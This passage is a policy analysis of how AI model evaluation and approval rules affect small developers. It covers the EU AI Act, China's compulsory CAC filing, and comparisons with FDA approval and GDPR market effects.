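Some duties are lighter for such a startup. Outside researchers can download the weights, so it does not have to build a system to give them access, and its duty to guard the weights ends when it publishes them. Safeguards are harder because, under the code, they should withstand fine-tuning attacks where the way the model is distributed makes that relevant. Samwald and colleagues suggest, among other measures, offering the model only as an online service at first, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

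### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus, to reduce the burden on business. Most of the amendment's relief for smaller companies concerns high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for the technical documentation of these systems. The main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

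The Omnibus did not change the evaluation duties for general-purpose models, so a startup that trains its own model above the threshold gained very little from it. A startup that uses someone else's model to sort job applications gained a lot. The two groups have different interests, though they often appear together in speeches about helping European startups. Startups that use other companies' models might benefit from strict duties on their suppliers, if these make the models more reliable.

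The difference is clearest in the fines. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, a small mid-cap now faces a maximum fine of 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is lower, as small and medium-sized companies already did. A small mid-cap with €100 million in revenue can therefore be fined up to €3 million. If the same company breaks the rules on general-purpose models, the higher figure applies, so it can be fined up to €15 million. Legislators could have extended the lower limit to model providers in the amendment that gave it to small mid-caps, but they did not.

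When a company sells products based on a model it trained, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most of those products, so the company does not have to deal with separate national authorities. If the office finds a breach, though, it can make the company pay the full cost of the supervision.

### The €400,000 and 17% estimates

Two figures recur in arguments about the Act, a compliance cost of up to €400,000 and an increase of up to 17% in development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats both to explain why companies might look for loopholes. Its sources for the €400,000 are a 2024 paper by Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese on the views of AI practitioners and the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which contains no estimate for the AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that opposes approval before release, had already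 used the figure in 2021 as the most that a small company would pay to deploy one high-risk system.

The 17% comes from Laurer, Renda and Yeung at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, who published a clarification of their cost estimates in 2021. They had studied high-risk systems under the Commission's original proposal, and 17% was the extra cost for a company with none of the required procedures in place. A company that already documented and tested its products would pay less. People who cite these figures often leave out such qualifications, although Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, do say that the €400,000 applies to only some types of AI system.

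Neither figure can be applied to frontier models. Slaughter and May note that the rules for general-purpose models were a late addition to the Act, so a study of the 2021 proposal could not have covered them. The two figures also give very different results for a training run that costs €1 billion. Compliance at 17% would cost €170 million, a huge burden, while €400,000 would be a trivial 0.04%.

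More recent estimates do not fill the gap. Mills reports that a February 2026 survey for ACT | The App Association, a trade group, put the average loss from delayed AI launches at €94,000 to €322,000 a year per European or British technology startup, and at €160,000 to €453,000 for small firms directly covered by the rules. These figures measure business that startups say they lost because of regulation in general, and most such firms do not train general-purpose models.

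As a rough calculation for these models, suppose a provider employs five evaluation and security specialists at $200,000 a year each and spends another $1 million on outside evaluators and computing. The total of $2 million is 0.2% of a $1 billion training run but about 14% of a $14 million one. The 14% is close to the often-quoted 17% only by coincidence. If these assumptions are roughly right, the duties add very little to the leaders' costs but are a real expense for a company that has only just crossed the threshold. Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, which the Commission must do when necessary, would therefore matter more to small developers than any simplified form.

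### Mistral and the other European developers

Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight and closed models, was at the centre of the political dispute over these rules. According to Slaughter and May, the rules nearly derailed the Act because of fears that they would hold back European developers such as Mistral. In July 2025 Mistral joined dozens of other European companies in asking for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

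The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. At least nine are European, including Mistral, the German companies Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, and the French startup Pleias. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

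A company that refuses to sign the code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which takes lawyers and technical staff. Meta can afford this much more easily than Pleias can. For a small developer, signing is probably the cheaper way to comply, so it may feel less voluntary. Slaughter and May also describe pressure to sign from the AI Office and from competitors having signed, even though signing does not guarantee compliance with the law. In return, signatories have a joint task force with the AI Office where they discuss how to apply the code. Unlike the August briefings at the White House, it is open to small companies.

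The list of signatories does not show which companies have models above the upper threshold, because a company can sign without having one. By a rough estimate, Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, may well be above it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The model has 123 billion parameters, so it would cross 10²⁵ operations at about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has not said how many it used, but Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3.1 models, which came out the same week. If Mistral Large 2 is above the threshold, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply for that model, but any newer model above the threshold has to comply now.

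There is little sign so far that the evaluation duties have kept European models off the market. Slaughter and May warned in September 2026 that uncertainty about the Act could delay some products in Europe, but named no developer that had withheld a model because of these duties. In the best-known case of a withheld model, Meta, a very large American company, decided in 2024 not to offer some of its Llama models in Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about privacy law, and the Act's duties for models had not yet begun.

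Like a compulsory British test, the EU's rules might drive away foreign startups that have few European customers. European developers cannot leave so easily because the rules apply in their home market. Their American and Chinese competitors have the same duties when they sell in Europe, but they can start elsewhere and enter Europe once they have the revenue to pay for compliance.

### The State Department's warning

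In October 2023, TNW's *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* relayed a Bloomberg report on a State Department analysis of the planned law. American officials expected it to hurt smaller European companies and benefit the biggest ones, which could cover the cost of compliance. They called some of the rules on large language models "vague or undefined", and objected that the Act focused on how companies develop models rather than how people use them. They also feared it would reduce investment and drive jobs abroad.

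The State Department officials were analysing the European Parliament's version of the Act. The final version requires safety evaluations only for models with systemic risk, so most small companies never have to do them. The code's allowances and the one-third rule for fine-tuning came later still. Legislators and the Commission therefore dealt with much of the problem the officials had described. The officials' warning still applies to small companies whose models cross 10²⁵ training operations. These companies have most of the duties of a large laboratory and face a higher maximum fine in proportion to their revenue.

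The complaint about vagueness has held up better. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Slaughter and May found in 2026 that many of the most important questions for providers were still open. A large company can pay lawyers to work through them, while a small one may stay further below the threshold than it needs to.

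The forecasts about investment and jobs are harder to judge. European developers had less money and computing power than American ones before the Act, so their present position does not show the law's effect. The Commission has also had the power to fine model providers for only four months. A cluster of European training runs just below 10²⁵ operations would be better evidence of harm, especially if developers elsewhere showed no such pattern.

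## China's compulsory assessment before public release

Unlike in the EU, where a provider decides when to release a model, a company in China that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first let the government test it. Officials can delay the launch until they are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had passed. The tests mainly concern political and other sensitive content, so they reveal little about what a test for dangerous abilities would cost, but they show how small firms fare under a compulsory system that covers companies of every size.

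### Which services need to pass

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; translation in AGORA) took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the mainland public, including through an API. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Research and internal use are exempt.

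Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the assessment requirement generally applies to every public chatbot and image generator. Officials may also apply it to some products meant only for businesses. The measures set no threshold for computing power, revenue or capability, so a two-person company has the same duty as Alibaba.

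The measures use the filing procedure from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after launch. Scholars therefore disagree about whether China has a register or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned filing into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. In the interviews, the lawyers described repeated official testing before launch, which supports Sheehan's view.

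### How a company files

Generative products need two filings, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality. The second filing, for the generative service itself, is much harder. Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets the form.
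2. It prepares the documents, which include a safety assessment report, a user agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the service and creates test accounts, some with its added content filters and some without.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
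6. The national CAC repeats the review. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to start a new filing.

The list of materials for the assessment does not include the model's weights, so developers have to disclose less than they otherwise might. Officials can still demand details of the training data and algorithms, but the measures require them to protect trade secrets.

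A startup could run out of money after several attempts at the assessment, although one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust its model and try again.

### What the technical standard requires

A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 details the tests. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, and nine are forms of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information.

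| What the company checks | Material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | At least 2,000 test questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in both checks |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | All training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
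| Training data, checked by software | All training data | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

A developer cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions, because the model should answer harmless ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The standard lets the developer of a specialised model, such as a medical one, leave out questions on subjects the model doesn't cover, but the model then has to refuse them.

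The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and update the question banks every month. This work is a fixed compliance cost, but the number of staff who monitor the service should match its scale.

The basic checks for a text-only service would cost roughly $10,600 at $20 an hour, which most startups could afford. People must check 4,000 items of training data and 1,600 answers, which takes 280 hours at an assumed three minutes each. Writing 3,000 questions at five minutes each takes another 250 hours. Retraining a model that fails or cleaning its training data would cost more, and a service that also handles images needs another 4,000 items checked.

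Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, but so did younger companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and ModelBest. The committee in charge posted the final text four months before it took effect, so any developer could read the pass marks, whereas small American developers cannot do so with the White House framework. However, the CAC does not publish the questions its own testers ask.

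### Content control and dangerous abilities

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns a model's ability to break into computer networks or help design a weapon, which are the main worries behind American and European testing. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, argues that the Chinese and American governments both want to examine models early because enforcement after release may come too late. But he stresses that China's system is closely tied to information control.

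A weak model can produce a banned political statement as easily as a strong one, so a content regulator such as China's has reason to test almost every public service, while a regulator testing for cyber capabilities can skip most of them. Content tests are also cheaper, because the people who judge the answers don't need to be virologists or have security clearances. A frontier test would therefore probably affect fewer small firms than China's assessment does, but cost each of them more.

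### The cost of waiting

The Guangzhou guide gives no fee or deadline. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, estimates that the full generative AI filing takes three to six months and the algorithm filing two to five months or more. These figures are rough, and no official statistics confirm them.

A hypothetical startup that spends $200,000 a month would spend $600,000 to $1.2 million during a full filing, many times the cost of the basic checks. If its model stayed competitive for only six months, the wait could take up half or all of that time.

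Established developers may avoid repeating this wait for every new model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The standard calls for an internal reassessment after an important update, and the CAC reported only one changed filing in September and October 2026. This suggests that most updates do not repeat the full process. If so, the wait mainly delays newcomers, while established developers can keep improving models that have already passed.

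Bit Wise expected some companies to respond by launching abroad first or selling to businesses. The CAC also seemed to recognise the problem. In August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs.

### How many services have passed

The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It separates filed services from registered applications, which use an already filed model and go through a simpler procedure. The table's earlier figures come from Cui (2025); Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*; and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

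| End of | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first eight approvals, in August 2023, went to companies and institutions including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, according to Asian Legal Business. The list has since become much more varied. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found startups such as Moonshot AI and Baichuan alongside internet giants, state laboratories, state media and government agencies.

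Many of these services come from a few rich cities. Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October, 26% of the national total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Shanghai had 211 registered applications by early August, about 29% of the national total at the end of that month, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

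### Whether small firms get through

The growth in filings is good evidence that the system does not limit the market to a few large companies. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* reports that more than half of the registered tools are foundation models (general models that others can build on) and that hundreds of companies are developing their own, so the list includes more than applications built on a few large models. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* puts the number of new firms founded in those six months at 55,000.

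But the registry counts services, and one company can file several. Many newcomers to the list are not small. In the spring of 2025 they included the delivery company Shunfeng, the phone and car maker Xiaomi, and a subsidiary of the video platform Douyin, according to MLex (2025). The number of filings also overstates the number of independent models, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may need a separate filing.

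The registry also leaves out companies that gave up or never applied, and the CAC does not publish failures. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them to the public. Without those 60, the share would be at most 56%. Other developers that had not completed filing may have been waiting, selling only to businesses, or trying to move into a different business.

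Comparing the 55,000 new firms with the far smaller total of services ever filed or registered does not fill this gap in the evidence, because many of the firms probably have no public product that needs approval.

Enforcement has removed some products. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, saying they lacked permits required under earlier rules. In July 2026 the CAC announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Some of these products probably belonged to small developers, but neither figure shows how many did, or how many products disappeared because their owners could not afford to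 comply.

### Registration through a model already on the list

A company that only calls a filed model through an API can register its application with the CAC's local office, without a national review. The Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report for registration, which Tech Jacks Solutions estimates takes two to three months. The startup that spends $200,000 a month would spend $400,000 to $600,000 while it waited, about half the cost of waiting for a full filing.

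Small firms increasingly have reason to choose local registration over a full filing, and the figures are consistent with this. From April to June 2025, local offices registered 74 applications, while the CAC accepted 93 full filings. In September and October 2026, there were 224 registrations and 133 filings.

AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, explains that full filing applies to models that a company develops, fine-tunes or deploys independently. A startup that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers would therefore be unable to use the simpler procedure. The $1 million fine-tuning project from the earlier example would create no provider duties in Europe, but it could require months of official review in China.

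If the startup's supplier later raised its prices, the startup could not quickly switch to a copy of its own. It might well find a cheaper filed model, since there are so many on the list. The rule therefore makes small firms dependent on suppliers that have passed the assessment, though not necessarily on the largest ones.

Local subsidies can reduce the cost further. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers vouchers towards the cost of using another company's model through an API. Companies can also get support for running such a model privately or renting computing power to develop their own.

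### Open-weight release

The interim measures regulate services offered to the mainland public and do not mention open weights. On a plain reading, a developer can publish a model's weights without filing but must file before offering the same model to the public as a chatbot or through an API. *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), Peking University's form for its own AI projects, records whether the underlying model is open source, whether it comes from China or abroad, and whether it has a filing number. Unfiled base models are evidently common enough for the university to track filing status.

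This gap makes some sense for a content regulator, because a person running a model at home has no audience. It would be a serious flaw in a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker needs only a private copy. The EU's evaluation duties have no such gap for the most powerful models.

Publishing weights may help a small Chinese developer compete. While its own chatbot waits for approval, it can build a reputation, including among the many developers abroad who already use Chinese models. A small Chinese firm that wants to run those weights in a public product must first complete a full filing of its own.

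## Evidence from drug approval, medical devices and privacy law

The rules for testing AI are too new to show much about their effect on competition, and China's register leaves out the developers that gave up, but economists have studied older rules in other industries for decades. American law requires new drugs and many medical devices to be approved before sale, and these approvals are the closest parallel to a licence for AI models. Europe's privacy law shows how a software market reacts when a new rule makes some suppliers look legally riskier than others, although it doesn't require approval.

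### Drug approval and the size of the firm

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before selling it. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how FDA regulation affected the research productivity of large and small companies, measuring size by research spending. Productivity could also have changed for scientific reasons, so Thomas used British trends as a guide to what would have happened without the FDA.

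Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than they lost in research. This is close to the prediction of Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs, although it doesn't show that the large companies had asked for the rules. Britain also tightened its drug regulation in this period, so the comparison measures only the additional effect of the American system.

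Large companies also got their drugs approved faster. To find out why, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including some that the FDA never approved. They found no consistent evidence that companies with bigger lobbying budgets received faster approvals, as would be expected if political influence explained the difference.

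Two other causes explained up to 70% of the large companies' advantage. The FDA was quicker with companies it knew from earlier applications, which alone accounted for 30% to 55% of the advantage. It was also quicker with the first drugs for a disease, when patients' groups were pressing hardest for a treatment.

Familiarity can speed up a review without favouritism. An examiner who has read ten applications from one company knows how it runs its trials and has less to check in the eleventh. But Carpenter and colleagues argue that a well-known company could keep this advantage even with a safety record slightly below average. CAISI already knows the largest laboratories, so they could gain the same advantage there. A newcomer might wait longer even if nobody intended it, and stricter lobbying rules would not shorten the wait.

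### The cost of going first

For medical devices, going first is a disadvantage. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and stents (small tubes that hold an artery open), whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorted these devices into 249 narrow categories. The first device in a category spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the second. Later devices had no significant delay.

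The delay seems to have come from working out what the application should contain, not from unfamiliar technology. The FDA sometimes opened a new category for a technology it already knew, such as a redesigned heart defibrillator. Among cardiovascular devices, the first in a new category still took five to seven months longer, and being the first of its technology made no measurable difference. Competitors could then copy what the first applicant and the FDA had worked out.

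Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published written guidance for nine types of device. Stern found that approval times for drug-releasing stents fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Only 15 of the 64 devices in the comparison came after the guidance, and approvals might have become faster anyway, so the exact reduction due to the guidance is uncertain. Even so, this is the best available evidence for publishing the procedural parts of the White House framework.

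Small companies seldom introduce the first device of its kind. Private firms with less than $500 million in revenue made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the truly new ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. Stern estimates that the delay ties up capital at a cost of at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The data cover only approved devices, so they omit any that a company abandoned because it could not afford the wait.

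The largest AI laboratories have been the first to go through review. If officials publish the procedures they work out with these companies, the next developer should have an easier review; otherwise, it may have to start from the beginning.

### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. High-risk devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the maker of a low-risk device generally just registers its factory. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared what happened to these types and to similar types that were not moved.

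| Change after the move | From high to moderate risk (12 types of device) | From moderate to low risk |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | 600% more, counting applications to the FDA | 72% more, counting patents |
| Innovation | 140% to 315% more patents and applications | 62% more patents, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Price of medical procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
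| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change | 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations |

The 600% increase was from a low base. A type of device attracted about one new firm every ten years before the change, and about seven every ten years afterwards. The fall in prices is also less certain than the table suggests. Rogers used a language model to match devices with the procedures in insurance claims. When human coders did the matching, the fall was only about 14%.

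After the move from high to moderate risk, the firms with the least experience of FDA reviews submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. The firms with the fewest assets increased their patenting most. Size and experience were unrelated in these data, so a well-funded newcomer could still be at a disadvantage if it doesn't know the review process. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European rules for medical software, also finds that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep companies, especially startups, out of the market.

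Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, which Rogers attributes to lawsuits. A company whose device had gone through FDA review could use that as a defence in court, and it lost this defence when the device moved to the lowest class. Large companies, which had assets to lose, then put more effort into safety. Small ones improved less, since a company that can't pay a judgment can go bankrupt instead. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not improve.

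Strict approval also keeps some products off the market. An LSE article on stents describes a time when European doctors had 39 to choose from and American doctors had 11, because the FDA required a large clinical trial and European regulators often did not. 81% of the European products never reached the United States, but those products made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. Counting missing products therefore overstated what American patients had lost, and counting cancelled AI models could mislead in the same way. European patients also had less evidence that their stents worked.

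### What a fee waiver is worth

The FDA charges companies for its reviews, but small companies can pay a reduced fee or none. A device company with annual sales of up to $100 million pays a quarter of the standard fee, and one with sales of up to $30 million pays nothing for its first high-risk application. A drug company with fewer than 500 employees can have the fee for its first application waived.

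These discounts offset very little of the cost of getting a device approved. The standard fee for a high-risk device has recently been a little over $500,000, while Rogers puts the average cost of getting such a device through the FDA at $75 million. A full waiver therefore saves less than 1% of that cost. For a moderate-risk device, the fee is roughly $25,000 and the average cost is $24 million.

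The averages come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of more than 200 companies, which had an interest in describing the process as expensive. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* criticises European research on similar grounds, because until 2026 the claim that delay reduces innovation there rested largely on companies' own reports. But even if the American companies overstated their costs tenfold, a full waiver for a high-risk device would cover only about 7% of the cost.

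A waiver also does not reduce delays. The companies in the survey said that approval of a high-risk device took an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA, compared with 11 months in Europe. Congress introduced device fees partly to pay for faster reviews, but Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* found no such improvement. Review times for high-risk devices had been falling by 8% a year before the fees and fell much more slowly afterwards, perhaps because the FDA had already made the easiest improvements.

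The value of a fee waiver to an AI developer would depend on how much of its testing cost was a government fee. If the government charged the full $5 million in the earlier example, a waiver would solve most of the problem. If the developer instead spent that money on its own engineers, lawyers and security, a waiver would save it nothing, and free secure computers or a guaranteed test date would help a small developer more.

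### Privacy law and the suppliers that websites dropped

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor counts and similar services. Throughout 2018, they scanned more than 27,000 popular websites over a connection that appeared to come from France and recorded which suppliers each site used.

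A week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the leading suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Concentration there had risen by 25% in the first week and was still 6% higher in December.

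This recovery doesn't prove that a strict rule's effect would also be temporary. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Use of these suppliers had also been growing for years, and continued growth could have hidden a lasting loss. The data stop in December 2018, so it is unclear how long the effect on advertising lasted.

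Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased. Even websites that the law did not cover because their audiences were outside the EU reduced their connections to suppliers.

The concentration seems to have come from the customers' choices. Each supplier that handled personal data added to a website's legal risk, so the website had a reason to drop the ones it knew least. A small supplier could lose business this way even if its own compliance cost nothing. Exempting a small AI developer from testing may not protect it for the same reason, since a bank worried about its own liability may still choose a model that a government has examined.

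Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a few European visitors made deeper cuts than those with many or none. They suggest this could be because EU fines can be based on all of a site's revenue, even if only 2% of its audience is in Europe. The AI Act's fines also depend on worldwide revenue, so a foreign developer with few European customers has a similar reason to be overcautious or to stay out of the European market.

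Some suppliers gained from the GDPR. Websites' use of privacy-related services more than doubled, which supports Tom Chavez's statement to the court that published rules create businesses. But Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the law coincided with lower venture capital investment in European technology firms. The drop in investment could do more lasting harm than the brief change in market shares, because websites can quickly return to suppliers they dropped, while a lack of funding may prevent new suppliers from starting at all.

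### Why mid-sized firms pay most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the combined cost of many kinds of regulation. They reviewed descriptions of 19,636 work tasks and identified 829 that involve complying with government rules. They used official data on jobs and wages to estimate the share of its wage bill that each firm spends on these tasks. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance, based on about three million annual observations of firms between 2002 and 2014.

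The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

The smallest firms pay least because many rules exempt them. As a firm grows, it loses exemptions, so its compliance work increases faster than its wage bill. Fortune (2024) calls this "a big hill to climb" for small businesses that want to expand. Above 500 employees, economies of scale become more important, because large firms can have specialists handle compliance for the whole company. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that differences in enforcement help explain the pattern.

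These estimates contradict the simplest form of the argument against testing, that the burden is always heaviest on the smallest firms. But they cover only existing firms, so they leave out people who decided not to start one because of the rules. They also exclude outside lawyers and the one-time work of learning the rules. In surveys, outside advisers account for 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, though the share is probably higher for a firm of ten people.

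An AI laboratory with 500 employees could easily be in this position. It might have just entered the FRONTIER Act tier that requires a yearly audit, but not yet have a compliance department. The EU's code of practice is better designed in this respect because its allowances extend to companies with up to 749 employees, including those of the size at which the American burden is heaviest.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

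Approval accounts for a much larger share of the cost of a medical device than testing does for a frontier model. The survey put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million, of which $75 million, or about 80%, was connected with the FDA. The $5 million test in the earlier example added only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The devastating losses Thomas found are therefore a poor guide to the effect on frontier laboratories, but a better one for the $1 million fine-tuning project, where the same test would make up 83% of the total cost.

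Relaxing a testing rule would probably not bring many new firms to the frontier either. Rogers measured entry in markets where approval was a main obstacle, whereas the main obstacle at the frontier is the cost of training.

Delay is more comparable, even though AI reviews are much shorter. The first device in a category spent an extra 7.2 months in review, equal to 16% of the 3.8 years it could expect to have the market to itself. For an AI model that stays competitive for six months, the 30-day window in the June executive order would take up about the same share of that time.

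The small number of frontier developers makes it hard to measure how testing affects them. Rogers's main high-risk comparison covered 12 types of device, few enough to require special statistical methods. With five or six leading laboratories, one bankruptcy or one rich new entrant could change the whole market for reasons unrelated to testing. Researchers have a better chance of finding an effect among the much larger group of companies that fine-tune models or build on them, if a rule covers those companies.

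Software is easy to copy and developers revise their models constantly, whereas a stent leaves the factory in the form that the FDA approved. Testing a model could therefore cost much less or much more than device approval, depending on whether a new version can rely on the original model's test. For moderate-risk devices, the law already lets a company rely on similarity to an existing device, at about a third of the cost of full approval.

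The FDA's approval requirements apply to companies of any size, whereas most American AI laws and bills have thresholds that exclude small developers. The findings on small drug and device companies are therefore weak evidence about developers below those thresholds. They are more relevant to China, which has no size threshold, although its content tests are far cheaper than a clinical trial. The result on mid-sized firms is more useful where thresholds exist, because it comes from an economy with many exemptions.

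The safety results for medical devices should not be applied to frontier models, because the FDA relaxed its rules for devices that doctors already understood well. Rogers estimates that moving a high-risk device type to the moderate-risk class makes it less safe until it has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from moderate to low risk, the figure is 63 years. Frontier models are much newer than that; OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty device, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a project with no assets.

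The findings about regulators are the easiest to apply to AI, because they depend more on how an agency works than on what it examines. Companies that know the examiners get through review faster, newcomers struggle with unfamiliar procedures, and clear instructions can save an applicant months. If CAISI published instructions for a first submission and reported how long first and repeat reviews take, small developers could see whether the instructions helped.
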